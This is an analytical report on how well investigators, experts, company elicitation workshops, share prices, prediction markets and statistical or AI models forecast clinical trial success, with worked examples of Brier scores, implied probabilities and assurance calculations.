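Benjamin and colleagues surveyed principal investigators, the researchers who lead trials, about trials they had just registered. From 2013 to 2017, the team searched ClinicalTrials.gov every month for new trials and emailed one investigator per trial a survey that took about five minutes. It asked for separate probabilities that the trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its primary endpoint, recruit as many patients as planned, and close by the planned date. Of 4,443 investigators, 740 replied (16.7%). The three samples below differ in size because it can be clear that a trial has missed its closing date years before anyone publishes its results.

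| Event | Trials | Mean forecast | Actual frequency | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary endpoint met | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Recruitment target met | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Closed on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events. Lowering every forecast by the average overestimate would reduce the Brier score by the square of that overestimate. For recruitment, the overestimate was 36.1 percentage points, so the score would fall by 0.13, from 0.38 to 0.25. Always forecasting the actual frequency of 42.7% would also score about 0.25. Optimism therefore accounts for almost all of the difference between the investigators' recruitment score and the score of that constant forecast.

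The same correction helps much less with primary endpoints, where it lowers the score from 0.25 to about 0.22. The calibration term (the paper's "calibration index") was 0.064, and average optimism explains 0.027 of that. The rest comes partly from errors that varied with the probability forecast and partly from chance. More than a third of the investigators gave forecasts of either 10% or less or 90% or more.

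Without any miscalibration, the score would have been about 0.19, roughly a quarter better than a constant forecast. This is a best case because the correction is based on the same trials used for scoring. Still, it suggests that the investigators had useful information about their trials but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. An AI system that ranked trials only as well as they did could beat them by being better calibrated.

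The AUC of 0.76 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.85) is weaker evidence about drugs than it looks. The sample mixed drugs with devices, food supplements and behavioural treatments, and 40% of the trials tested treatments that were already approved, so some of the ranking may reflect differences between types of trial. Each investigator also forecast only one trial, so the AUC compares one person's 70% with another person's 50%. It does not show that any of them could rank several programmes, as a portfolio committee must.

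The low response rate is also a concern, although respondents had citation records similar to those of a random sample of 100 non-respondents. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that trials with positive results were more likely to report in time for the analysis. If so, the investigators were more overoptimistic than the table shows.

### Experts forecasting other people's trials

Outside experts should predict trial results better if the only problem is optimism about one's own work. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 specialists in lung, colorectal and genitourinary cancer to forecast five ongoing trials in their own subspecialty. On average, the specialists gave a 34% chance of a positive result, and 40% of the trials were positive, so as a group they were slightly pessimistic.

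The oncologists had a mean Brier score of 0.29, better than the 0.33 expected from random probabilities but worse than always forecasting 50%. They knew roughly how often cancer trials succeed, but with an AUC of 0.52, they showed almost no ability to tell which trials would.

The paper also gives a score of 0.19 for an algorithm based on historical success rates. If 40% of equally weighted trials succeed, a forecast that gives every trial the same probability can't score below 0.24, so the algorithm presumably used different rates for different groups of trials, or some trials counted more than others.

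Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) reported a more encouraging result in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*. They randomly assigned 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma to two groups. One group first forecast five recently completed trials and received feedback on its accuracy, while the other had no training. Both groups then forecast 25 ongoing trials, making 1,217 forecasts in total. The Brier score was 0.21 with feedback and 0.22 without, a difference well within what chance could produce. But both groups were significantly more accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, and the AUCs were 0.73 with feedback and 0.70 without.

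That last comparison is weak, because a base-rate forecast would also have scored 0.21 if 30% of the trials were positive. The AUCs are better evidence of skill. Both arms of the training experiment had a calibration index of only 0.01, so feedback had little miscalibration to correct. The experiment doesn't show whether feedback would help people as overconfident as the principal investigators.

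The two cancer studies may disagree less than their AUCs suggest. If the oncologists in each subspecialty all forecast the same five trials, the first study had only 15 outcomes, six of them positive. With so few outcomes, a single set of forecasts with no skill could easily have an AUC anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Recruiting more oncologists would not have fixed this, because they would have forecast the same 15 outcomes.

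In neurology, Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, asked 71 experts a harder question. The experts had to predict the results in both the treatment and placebo groups of a trial, not just whether it would succeed. There was one trial each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. The team used a version of the Brier score that penalises near misses less than distant ones, and compared the experts' averaged forecasts with a noncommittal forecast:

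| Trial | Pooled experts | Noncommittal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.340 | 0.185 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| ALS | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Only 18% of the individual experts beat the noncommittal forecast. The experts also gave ranges that they were 95% sure would contain the results, but the results fell within those ranges for only 44% of the experts. Three trials are too few to estimate how well neurologists predict trial results in general. The ranges are more informative because they show that many experts had considered the actual results very unlikely.

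### Pooling forecasts

Averaging several experts' forecasts usually improves the Brier score, but part of that improvement is guaranteed by arithmetic. For any trial,

average individual penalty = penalty of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Suppose two experts give a trial chances of success of 20% and 80%, and it succeeds. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. The average of their forecasts, 50%, has a squared error of 0.25. The improvement of 0.09 comes entirely from their disagreement and would have been the same if the trial had failed.

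Pooling the oncologists' forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.25. If the pool was a simple average, an improvement of that size means individual forecasts typically differed from the average by about 20 percentage points. Averaging out that noise would explain the improvement without any hidden knowledge among the experts. The pooled forecasts still didn't rank the trials usefully, with an AUC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

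Averaging also cannot remove an error that most experts share, which may have been the problem with the stroke forecasts. Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin, who worked on several of these studies, reviewed five studies of trial forecasting in 2023 and concluded that individual experts' forecasts are often uninformative but that pooled forecasts have some predictive value. The pooled oncology and neurology forecasts above had little, so the benefit of pooling probably varies a lot between sets of trials.

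Recent evidence from psychology is also modest. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers' average beliefs with the results of repeated experiments. The correlation was 0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.58.

Selecting forecasters for skill might improve predictions more than adding forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which covers forecasting in general, recommends small crowds of selected forecasters. But selection requires a track record, which takes a long time to build from trial results. The oncologists made five forecasts each, far too few to distinguish skill from luck.

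Expert panels can appear much more accurate when scored more loosely. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, describe a panel that in 2001 predicted advances in Alzheimer's and heart disease. In 2017 other experts judged 15 of its 17 predictions to be close to correct or "directionally correct". The panel also missed three breakthroughs. Directionally correct predictions may be useful for planning research, but a company can't use them as probabilities in a valuation.

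### Why the forecasts go wrong

Optimism fits the errors in the investigators' recruitment and timing forecasts well, but it doesn't explain the oncologists' errors, since their mean forecast was slightly below the actual success rate. The oncologists did poorly because they varied their forecasts widely between trials without knowing which would succeed.

A personal stake could make investigators more optimistic than outsiders, but a survey of trial leaders alone can't test this. The neurology study included both co-investigators and independent experts, and found them about equally accurate. This is some evidence against personal stake as the main cause, though a co-investigator has less to lose from a failed trial than its leader does.

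Specialist knowledge may make experts overconfident even when they have no personal stake in the result. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts about attempts to repeat published mouse experiments. On average, the experts expected a 75% chance of statistical significance, but none of the five attempts with known results achieved it. Experts did somewhat worse on the studies closest to their own research, with a Brier score of 0.61 against 0.52 elsewhere, although the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. Because all five attempts failed, lower forecasts always scored better, so the comparison can't show whether specialists are worse at ranking experiments.

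People may also not state what they believe when they have no incentive to be accurate. Benjamin and colleagues did not pay the principal investigators for accuracy. Some may have wanted to sound confident about their trials, and others may have answered 50% because they thought a researcher ought to be uncertain before randomising patients. About 98% of the primary-endpoint forecasts were multiples of five or similarly round values, which could mean that the investigators put little effort into them. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from sincere mistakes using a survey with one question format and no reward for accuracy.

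Some investigators may also have misunderstood the statistics of their own trials. Researchers often design a trial with 80% power, which gives it an 80% chance of a significant result *if* the treatment has the effect they assumed. The treatment may have no effect, so the overall chance of success should usually be lower than 80%. Yet 22% of the investigators forecast a chance of 90% or more.

Ignoring base rates is another plausible cause, but these studies test it only indirectly. The oncologists' average forecast was close to the actual success rate, so as a group they seem to have known the base rate. They may still have moved too far from it when judging a particular drug. A project described in Pandemic PACT's *Time-Sensitive Human Forest and Model Forecasts for COVID-19 Vaccine and Treatment Trials* tried to counter this tendency by having a crowd base its forecasts of phase transitions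 on classes of similar past trials.

Some trial results are unpredictable, and a Brier score alone does not show how much of a forecaster's error was unavoidable rather than due to poor judgement. If another forecaster does clearly better on the same trials, some of the first forecaster's error was avoidable.

### How companies elicit probabilities from their staff

None of these studies tested a company's portfolio committee. In the principal investigator study, only 15 of the 104 trials with known primary outcomes had a purely commercial sponsor. A committee usually sees unpublished data, discusses them at length and compares several programmes, all of which could improve its forecasts. But it also hears from teams whose programmes may end if the forecast is too low, which could push its forecasts up. The academic results don't show which effect is stronger.

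The simplest method companies use is to take an industry success rate and let the project team adjust it. In *Improving the assessment of the probability of success* (2021), Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues, most of whom worked at the drug company Novartis, criticise these adjustments as open to bias and likely to be inconsistent between programmes.

A more formal approach is to ask experts about the drug's effect and calculate the probability of success from their answers. This probability is called assurance when success means a statistically significant result. In a hypothetical example, a trial has a 90% chance of success if the drug works as hoped and a 2.5% chance if it does nothing. If experts consider the two equally likely, the assurance is 46%. *Practical experiences of adopting assurance as a quantitative framework*, by Crisp, Best and colleagues, describes its use when a company's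 governance board reviews project proposals.

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) introduced formal elicitation in 2014, and slides from a tutorial at PAGE, a conference on modelling drug data, put the number of exercises at more than 60. According to Dallow and colleagues (2018), in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*, the company routinely uses it at important project milestones. GSK follows the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), as does Novartis. Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, describe the procedure:

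1. The organisers define the quantity, choose four to eight experts, and give them all the same file of evidence.
2. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range for the quantity, then a median, then two points that divide the range into three equally likely parts.
3. A facilitator reveals the answers, and the experts explain their reasoning.
4. The group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion, and the facilitator fits a probability distribution to the answers.

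The private answers keep the first speaker from influencing everyone else. The imaginary observer lets experts settle on one distribution even if they still disagree.

Novartis also uses expert judgement for risks that trial data don't cover. Hampson and colleagues had teams rate five such risks as low, medium or high, including disagreement with regulators and manufacturing problems. To turn the ratings into probabilities, they sent a survey to 46 senior colleagues and used 30 of the replies. The survey described programmes with different ratings, all with positive Phase 3 results, and asked how many out of 100 such programmes would still fail to win approval and market access.

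The method uses survey answers to adjust the odds of a benchmark approval rate. Respondents were told that about 90% of applications succeed, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, they think that programmes with a certain set of ratings would succeed 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. That is a third of the odds they were given, so the method divides the benchmark odds by three, which lowers a benchmark of 88% to 71%. The adjustment is consistent from one programme to the next, but it may still be wrong because its size comes from opinions about hypothetical programmes, not from the results of real ones.

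### A check against results at Novartis

Companies have published more about how they elicit probabilities than about how accurate those probabilities were. Holzhauer and colleagues provide one check, for Novartis's asthma drug fevipiprant. They held a four-hour workshop when the Phase 3 trials were nearly complete but the results were not yet available. Two of the five experts worked on the drug, and three came from elsewhere in the company.

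Phase 2 had shown that the drug reduced a type of inflammatory cell in patients' sputum, but had not measured its effect on asthma attacks, the primary endpoint of the main Phase 3 trials. The experts therefore estimated how much a given reduction in these cells would reduce attacks. For a 65% reduction in cells, close to the median estimate from Phase 2, they settled on a median reduction in attacks of about 33%, with a 90% interval from 12% to 56%. Novartis wanted attacks to fall by at least 40%, and the experts gave that a 30% chance.

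Success also required an improvement in lung function, so the experts had to judge how closely the two effects were related. A drug with a 30% chance of reaching each of two targets has a 9% chance of reaching both if they are independent and a 30% chance if they always occur together. The experts gave a 70% chance that both effects would fall on the same side of their medians, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. The odds of success changed by a factor of up to two across the correlations that Holzhauer and colleagues tried.

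Holzhauer and colleagues report that the experts' judgements were "well aligned" with the final results. The timing makes this a fair test of what the experts knew at the workshop, but it covers only one drug, and an interval from 12% to 56% is wide enough to fit many different results. It also did not test the original go/no-go decision, because Novartis had already decided to start Phase 3 with less information, before some of the studies in the experts' evidence file existed.

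## What share prices and prediction markets reveal about trial outcomes

Investors also forecast trial results, and unlike the academic experts in most forecasting studies, they lose money when they are wrong. Their forecasts affect share prices and, more recently, prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. If these prices predict trial results well, an AI system's forecasts should be tested against both them and the base rate.

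### The probability implied by a share price

Suppose an invented company has one drug in Phase 3. Its shares trade at $20, and they would be worth $32 if the trial succeeds and $8 if it fails. If investors pay exactly what they expect the shares to be worth, then

20 = 32p + 8(1 − p)

and *p* = (20 − 8)/(32 − 8) = 50%. Put another way, the implied probability is the loss on failure divided by the sum of the loss and the gain on success, here 12/(12 + 12).

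Before the result, an analyst can observe only the $20 share price. Afterwards she sees the price following either success or failure, but never both. Suppose the trial fails and the shares drop to $8. The implied chance of success was 50% if success would have taken the shares to $32, 25% if to $56, and 75% if to $24. She can estimate the missing price from how similar companies' shares reacted, but those reactions are only partly predictable. *New drugs and stock market* describes a machine-learning model that sorted price changes after trial news into classes, with an overall AUC above 0.7.

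After a success, the analyst can at least calculate an upper limit on the chance of success implied by the earlier share price, because shares can't be worth less than nothing. Fortune (2023) reported that the market value of Tempest Therapeutics rose from $3 million to $130 million when its cancer drug did well in a trial run by Roche. Even if failure would have made the company worthless, the earlier price implied at most a 3/130 chance of success, or 2.3%. The value soon fell to $54 million, which raises the limit to 5.6%. A single success doesn't show that investors were wrong to think success so unlikely.

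Share prices also change for reasons unrelated to the trial. If a competitor's drug fails, investors may expect the invented company's drug to sell more, which would make its shares worth $40 after a success instead of $32. The price then rises to $24, even though the chance of success is still 50%. An analyst who still assumes $32 would calculate a 67% chance. Investors may also pay less than the expected value because they dislike the risk of losing 60% in a day. If they pay $20 for shares with an expected value of $22, the true chance is 58%. This discount may be small, since investors can limit the risk from any one trial by owning shares in many companies.

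Estimating a trial's chance of success from share prices works worst for companies with many drugs. Novartis shares fell 11% when its drug del-desiran failed in 2026, KSL reported. That fall implies that investors saw a 50% chance of success if good news would have raised the shares by 11%, but a 69% chance if it would have raised them by 5%.

### How far prices move on trial results

Financial economists measure these reactions with event studies. They estimate a company's expected return from how its shares normally move with the market, then subtract it from the actual return around the announcement to get the abnormal return.

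*The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort and colleagues, 2022) covers 13,807 trials at 379 listed US companies from 2000 to 2020.

| Outcome | Average abnormal return, first day | First two days |
|---|---|---|
| Early positive outcome | +5.31% | +6.35% |
| Primary endpoint met | +0.46% | +0.54% |
| Primary endpoint missed | −1.97% | −2.71% |
| Stopped for lack of efficacy | −1.70% | −2.43% |
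| Stopped for safety | −0.75% | −0.82% |

The reactions behind these averages ranged from a loss of 100% to a gain of 485%. The type of company mattered most. Reactions were 8.3 percentage points larger at early-stage biotechnology companies than at big pharmaceutical companies, after adjustment for the trial's phase, size, design, disease area and outcome. Together, these characteristics left much of the variation unexplained. The paper used the date with the largest price moves as the event date for each outcome, which may slightly exaggerate the reactions.

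*Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* (Hwang, 2013) examined 24 announcements by seven large companies. Over the three trading days ending with the announcement, the median abnormal return was +0.8% for the 16 positive results and −2.0% for the eight negative ones.

In both studies, prices moved further on bad news than on good. That would make sense if investors usually expected success, because only the unexpected part of the news should move the price. Dividing the loss by the loss plus the gain gives an implied probability of success of 81% for the endpoint results in Singh and colleagues' data and 71% for Hwang's. But neither figure is a reliable estimate of what investors believed, because the formula requires the gain and the loss for the *same* trial. All eight of Hwang's negative results came from Phase 3, while 11 of the 16 positive ones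 came from earlier phases. The losses may have been larger because the Phase 3 trials mattered more to the companies.

A small share-price reaction can mean that investors predicted the result well or that the drug hardly affects the company's value. *Do investors value the FDA orphan drug designation?* cites earlier studies in which approval raised share prices by only 0.35% to 1.53%, and attributes this to investors having already taken most of the information into account. Testing whether investors are well calibrated would require calculating the probabilities implied by share prices before the results and scoring them against the outcomes, which neither event study does.

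### Price changes before the announcement

Share prices sometimes move in the right direction well before a company announces a result. *Biotechnology stock prices before public announcements* (2000) covers 98 products in Phase 3 trials between 1990 and 1998. From 120 to 3 trading days before the announcement, the shares rose by an average of 27% for products that succeeded and fell by 4% for products that failed. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0007), and the paper presents it as indirect evidence of insider trading. For 49 products awaiting an FDA advisory panel, the gap was smaller, 27% against 13%, and could easily have been due to chance.

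*Company Stock Prices Before and After Public Announcements Related to Oncology Drugs* (Rothenstein, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2011) looked for the same pattern in cancer drugs. According to Hwang's summary, both papers found measurable price changes before important trial announcements.

However, the share prices of companies whose trials succeed and those whose trials fail would diverge before the announcement even if nobody leaked anything. Suppose many companies like the invented one trade at $20, each with a 50% chance of success. Over the following months, public news, such as the result of a rival's similar drug, raises the chance to 70% for half of them and lowers it to 30% for the rest. Shares in the first group rise to $24.80, and shares in the second fall to $15.20. Of the companies that later succeed, 70% had good news, so their shares have risen by an average of 9.6% by the time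 of the announcement. Shares of the companies that later fail have fallen by the same average percentage. The gap is 19 percentage points without any insider trading, compared with 31 points in the Phase 3 data.

The timing of the drift is a better clue to whether results leaked. Most large trials are blinded, so patients and doctors don't know who is receiving the drug, and no overall result exists to leak until the sponsor unblinds the data. Gradual drift over months therefore suggests public news or skilled research, while a sudden move in the last few days suggests a leak. Singh and colleagues found no significant abnormal returns on the day before the announcement. In Hwang's sample, abnormal returns two days before the announcement were positive for only eight of the 16 positive announcements, about what chance would produce.

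This is evidence against widespread last-minute leaks, but an average over thousands of trials could hide a few leaks, and insiders may trade weeks earlier. Prosecutions are a poor guide to how common insider trading is. Fierce Biotech's *Betting on biotech* cites a University of Technology Sydney estimate that US regulators uncover only about 15% of it.

Leaked trial results would make share prices an unfair comparison for an AI system that uses only public evidence, because even the best possible forecast from that evidence could be less accurate than a price that reflects the actual result. If the system uses recent share prices as an input, it could also benefit from a leak and appear better at assessing the drug than it is. An evaluator can reduce both problems by using only prices from before the sponsor unblinds the data.

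### Public markets on trials and approvals

A prediction-market contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Traders know both payoffs in advance, which avoids the main weakness of share prices. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* suggested drug approvals as a subject, because these contracts work best when an objective event settles them at a specific time.

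Polymarket lists contracts on FDA decisions, but few people trade them. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trading, a 2025 contract on the approval of the drug aficamten drew about $8,000 from 38 traders. A 2026 contract on a Merck combination for kidney cancer drew $322 from 21 traders. By comparison, Asterisk magazine put the median trading volume of contracts on risks such as wars at $82,000.

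Many of these contracts have little to do with whether a drug works. One from June 2026 was on whether the FDA would approve a new manufacturing contractor for the drug Arcalyst. An approval more than two weeks after the expected decision date would have counted as a "no". Webull's *Kalshi Will Let Traders Bet on FDA Drug Approvals* describes a contract on Camurus's hormone drug Oclaiz that fell from 82% to zero when the FDA rejected the drug over inspection problems at an outside factory. An event with an 82% chance should fail to happen 18% of the time, so this one case is weak evidence of miscalibration. But by Polymarket's own analysis, factory problems caused seven of the nine rejections among its resolved contracts. An AI system could predict every primary endpoint correctly and still have no advantage in forecasting those seven.

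In July 2026, the regulated US exchange Kalshi launched 13 contracts on drug trials and approvals (Semafor, *Kalshi bets on Wall Street*, 2026). One covers a Phase 3 trial of the Alzheimer's drug AR1001. According to the law firm Steptoe, each contract is settled using a public document, such as an FDA approval letter or the primary endpoint registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, and the AI company AppliedXL defines in advance how to interpret it. These contracts therefore meet most of the requirements for a checkable forecast.

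Before Kalshi launched its drug contracts in July, less than $50,000 had been wagered on all of its biotech contracts, according to Fierce Biotech. Webull reports that in the last week of June, Kalshi's users traded $3.6 million on all science and technology contracts and $5.4 billion on sports.

There appears to be no published calibration record for trial or approval questions on Kalshi, Polymarket, or sites such as Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without betting. In August, Integrity Research's *AppliedXL Partners with Kalshi to Launch Biotech Prediction Markets Pilot* (2026) still described the programme as a pilot whose performance the two companies were studying. Thirteen contracts would be too few to show whether the prices are well calibrated. Even if all of them traded at 60 cents, the margin of error on the observed success rate would be 27 percentage points.

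Results from other fields are mixed. A Federal Reserve paper, described in Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026), found that Kalshi may outperform surveys and traditional derivatives at forecasting important economic data. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers traded on whether experiments would support 22 social science hypotheses, and neither the market nor a survey of the same people predicted the results well. That market had only 39 active traders, so it resembles the existing drug contracts more closely than an inflation market does.

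### Markets inside drug companies

An internal market could cover early programmes and draw on data that outsiders never see. *Ideometrics* names Eli Lilly among the companies that have experimented with one, but gives no results. Pharmaceutical prediction markets have been discussed since at least 2008, when the forecasting journal *Foresight* ran a feature on them. *Prediction Markets for Forecasting Drug Development* (Graefe, 2010) introduced a regular column on such markets.

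Only a few employees know enough about any one programme to trade on it, which makes it hard to find someone to take the other side of a bet. In a 2014 patent application, *Pari-Mutuel Prediction Markets and Their Uses*, Rubin, Tomlinson and Kessler proposed avoiding this problem by putting all stakes into a pool that the winners share. If employees stake 600 points on success and 400 on failure, the implied chance of success is 60%. However, if ten employees have all read the same internal report, their bets will still mostly reflect what is in it. Without published forecasts and outcomes, there is no way to tell whether these markets did better than the structured expert workshops at GSK and Novartis.

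### Markets as a comparison for AI forecasts

A market price is a useful comparison because it is public and dated, and the AI vendor can't choose it after the result. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it. An AI system can beat the base rate using only the success rates of different types of trial, but beating an actively traded market takes information or judgement that well-motivated investors lack.

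Researchers in other fields already compare AI forecasts with market prices. Prophet Arena, described by UChicago Computer Science, tests AI systems on unresolved Kalshi events with high trading volume. Few drug contracts would currently trade enough to qualify. Li and colleagues took their questions from Polymarket but did not compare the models with its prices, so the models' narrow improvement on the base rate doesn't show how they would do against traders.

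For a fair test, the evaluator should record the AI forecast and the market price at the same moment, since a later price may reflect news that the AI system did not have. The average of the two forecasts is also worth scoring. If the AI system has a Brier score of 0.22, the market has a score of 0.20, and their forecasts typically differ by 30 percentage points, the average scores about 0.19. A company could therefore gain from consulting the AI system even though it is less accurate than the market.

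Thin trading is the most immediate problem. When traders have bet only $322 on a contract, nobody can earn enough by correcting the price to justify reading the trial protocol, so beating that price is weak evidence that an AI forecasts well. Windisch also points out in *Clinical Trial Prediction Markets* that someone with an interest in a trial's failure could move the odds in a thin market by betting heavily against the trial.

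Insider knowledge is a harder problem because it can make a price either more accurate or less accurate. A trader who knows the unblinded result will push the price towards the truth. But in an example from Windisch, staff at one hospital see their first five patients do badly and bet against the trial. The price falls because of bad luck at one site, but outsiders may read it as a judgement on the whole trial. Other traders can amplify such bets. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found signs of insider trading in contracts on military events and noted that fast traders can spot these bets in Polymarket's public records and copy them.

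Kalshi requires traders to verify their employment and bars anyone with material non-public information. Enforcing this will be difficult because so many people work on each trial. David Tsai, who manages clinical operations at Scribe Therapeutics, told PharmaVoice that a typical trial at several hospitals involves "easily over 100 people". Some of these people could also change the trial's result. In Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'* (2026), Tsai gives the example of a pharmacist who bets on a cancer trial and then alters the infusion rate.

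Kalshi replies that short sellers already profit from failed trials on a much larger scale. Windisch is only partly convinced, because stock exchanges usually have stricter identity checks and a large company's share price rarely depends on one trial. The law firm Fenwick adds that prediction markets let people profit from secrets at private companies, which have no publicly traded shares.

Kalshi lists only late-stage trials, and only after enrolment has closed, so that the odds can't discourage patients from joining. Windisch also recommends waiting until enrolment closes. This is sensible, but it means the price appears after the company has committed to Phase 3. The price can help validate an AI system's method, but it comes too late to inform the go/no-go decision after Phase 2. Endpoint Arena, a smaller platform, covers Phase 2 trials, but its users trade with play money, and its own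 AI model sets the opening odds.

Those opening odds show how a market can stop being an independent comparison for AI forecasts. AppliedXL also sells AI-generated probabilities of success to investors. Integrity Research says the company produces them independently of Kalshi's prices, but if its clients trade on them, the forecasts will influence the prices. Using several AI systems as traders may not help much, because they can make large errors on the same questions. In Li and colleagues' test, the average correlation between six language models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.62 on those resolved after mid-2025. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome gives every sensible forecaster a large error.

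If traders copy an AI system's forecasts, the system's skill score against the market will be close to zero, however good or bad the forecasts are. An evaluator can keep the forecasts secret until the contracts settle, but can't stop traders from using the same underlying language model.

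## How statistical and AI models produce a probability of success

A model can estimate the probability of success from the drug's own earlier results, the outcomes of other programmes, the text of the trial protocol or a simulation of the disease. All of these work worst for a drug with a new mechanism of action, because there is little experience to learn from. This gap is serious because In Vivo's *Why Products Fail in Phase III* (2006) named a new mechanism as the most important predictor of failure in pivotal trials, which are meant to support approval.

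### Averaging a trial's power over the drug's possible effects

Assurance averages a trial's power (its chance of a significant result for a given drug effect) over every effect the drug might have:

Assurance = ∫ power(δ) × p(δ) dδ

Here δ is the drug's true effect, and p(δ), the prior, describes how plausible each effect is before the trial. The calculation needs only the prior and the trial's design, not training data, and it gives the probability that the trial will meet its primary endpoint.

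Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the trial will estimate the effect with a standard error of *e*. The integral then simplifies to

Assurance = Φ((m − 1.96e)/√(e² + s²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

In an invented example, a company plans a Phase 3 trial with 336 patients in each group. The endpoint is a symptom scale on which individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the estimated benefit, *e*, is therefore 1.54 points, and the trial needs an observed benefit of just over 3 points to reach statistical significance. Its power, the chance of reaching that threshold, is 90% if the true benefit is 5 points, 25% if it is 2 points and 2.5% if the drug does nothing.

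The company chose 5 points because a Phase 2 trial with 178 patients had found that benefit. But a trial of that size has a standard error of 3 points. If the Phase 2 result is the only evidence, *m* is 5, *s* is 3 and the assurance is 72%.

Even 72% is probably too high, because companies tend to continue with drugs that were lucky in Phase 2. Suppose the true effects of earlier drugs for the disease averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Combining that history with the Phase 2 result gives the drug's effect a mean of 3.2 points and a standard deviation of 2.4, and the assurance falls to 52%. Doubling the size of the trial raises the assurance to 66%. No increase in size can raise it above 91%, the probability that the drug has any benefit.

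Unlike a base rate, assurance can give two drugs for the same disease different probabilities because one did better in Phase 2. Its weak point is the prior. If a drug has a new mechanism, the effects of earlier drugs may not predict its effect well, and the choice of prior becomes a matter of opinion. Phase 2 may also have measured a different endpoint from Phase 3, as it did for Novartis's asthma drug fevipiprant. Beyond the workshop on that drug, there is little public evidence on whether assurance is well calibrated in practice.

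Language models might help gather evidence for the prior. *Learning from Literature* (Gong, Roychoudhury and colleagues, 2026) combines them with Bayesian hierarchical modelling to design cancer trials. A hierarchical model pools the results of related trials but allows their true effects to differ. However, failed trials often go unpublished, so a prior based only on the literature is likely to be too optimistic.

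### Learning from past programmes

The MIT researchers who estimated the 13.8% approval rate also built one of the best-known forecasting models. In *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, Lo, Siah and Wong (2019) used several thousand programmes from 2003 to 2015, with more than 140 features of each drug and its trials. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Each programme becomes a row in a table, with columns for the drug, the disease, the trial's design and result, and the sponsor's past success.
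2. Most rows have gaps, so the researchers estimate the missing entries from the rest of the data. Discarding incomplete rows would leave a small and unrepresentative sample.
3. Each row gets a label of 1 if the programme won approval and 0 if it failed.
4. An algorithm such as a random forest learns to predict the label. It builds hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts programmes by a series of questions, for instance whether the trial met its endpoint. A tree's forecast for a new programme is the success rate of the past programmes in the same group, and the forest averages the trees.

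The model's output is a base rate for a narrow group of similar programmes. Its AUC was 0.78 for predicting approval after Phase 2 and 0.81 after Phase 3. The most useful features included the trial's result, how fast it recruited, whether the drug was already approved for another disease, and the sponsor's track record.

Some of these features exist only once a trial has finished. That is reasonable for a company that has just completed Phase 2 and wants to know the chance of approval, but a company can't use the Phase 3 model to decide whether to start Phase 3. *Use Artificial Intelligence to Predict Regulatory Approval*, a more recent study, has the same limitation. It gave the language model GPT-5-mini published reports of Phase 3 cancer trials and obtained a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on approvals and on non-approvals) of 96%. The most influential inputs included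 the drug's measured effect and overall survival, and once those are known, most of the uncertainty that matters to a go/no-go decision has gone.

*Predicting drug approvals* (Siah et al., 2021) describes a contest Novartis then held to improve on the MIT model. More than 50 teams of employees took part, and the two winners had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the original. The winners added new data and features, which suggests that people who know drug development can find useful information missing from a standard database. Part of their lead may be luck, since the best of more than 50 scores usually overstates how well a model performs. The AUCs also don't measure calibration.

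Newer systems draw on more kinds of data. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes inClinico, which predicts whether a drug will advance from Phase 2 to Phase 3. Its developers trained it on more than 55,000 trials that began before 2018, and its inputs include molecular biology data, chemical structures, biological targets and trial designs.

A database model improves on a base rate by using many characteristics of a drug. But when a drug has a new mechanism, the model can only group it with drugs that resemble it in other ways, such as disease and sponsor. Such a drug from a small company may then get a low forecast mainly because small companies' drugs have often failed.

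### What human genetics adds

Genetic evidence can help forecast the success of drugs with new mechanisms because it exists before anyone has tested such a drug. For example, some people inherit a variant that makes the protein PCSK9 less active, and they have lower cholesterol and less heart disease. This natural experiment suggested that a drug blocking the protein would help other patients, and such drugs do help them.

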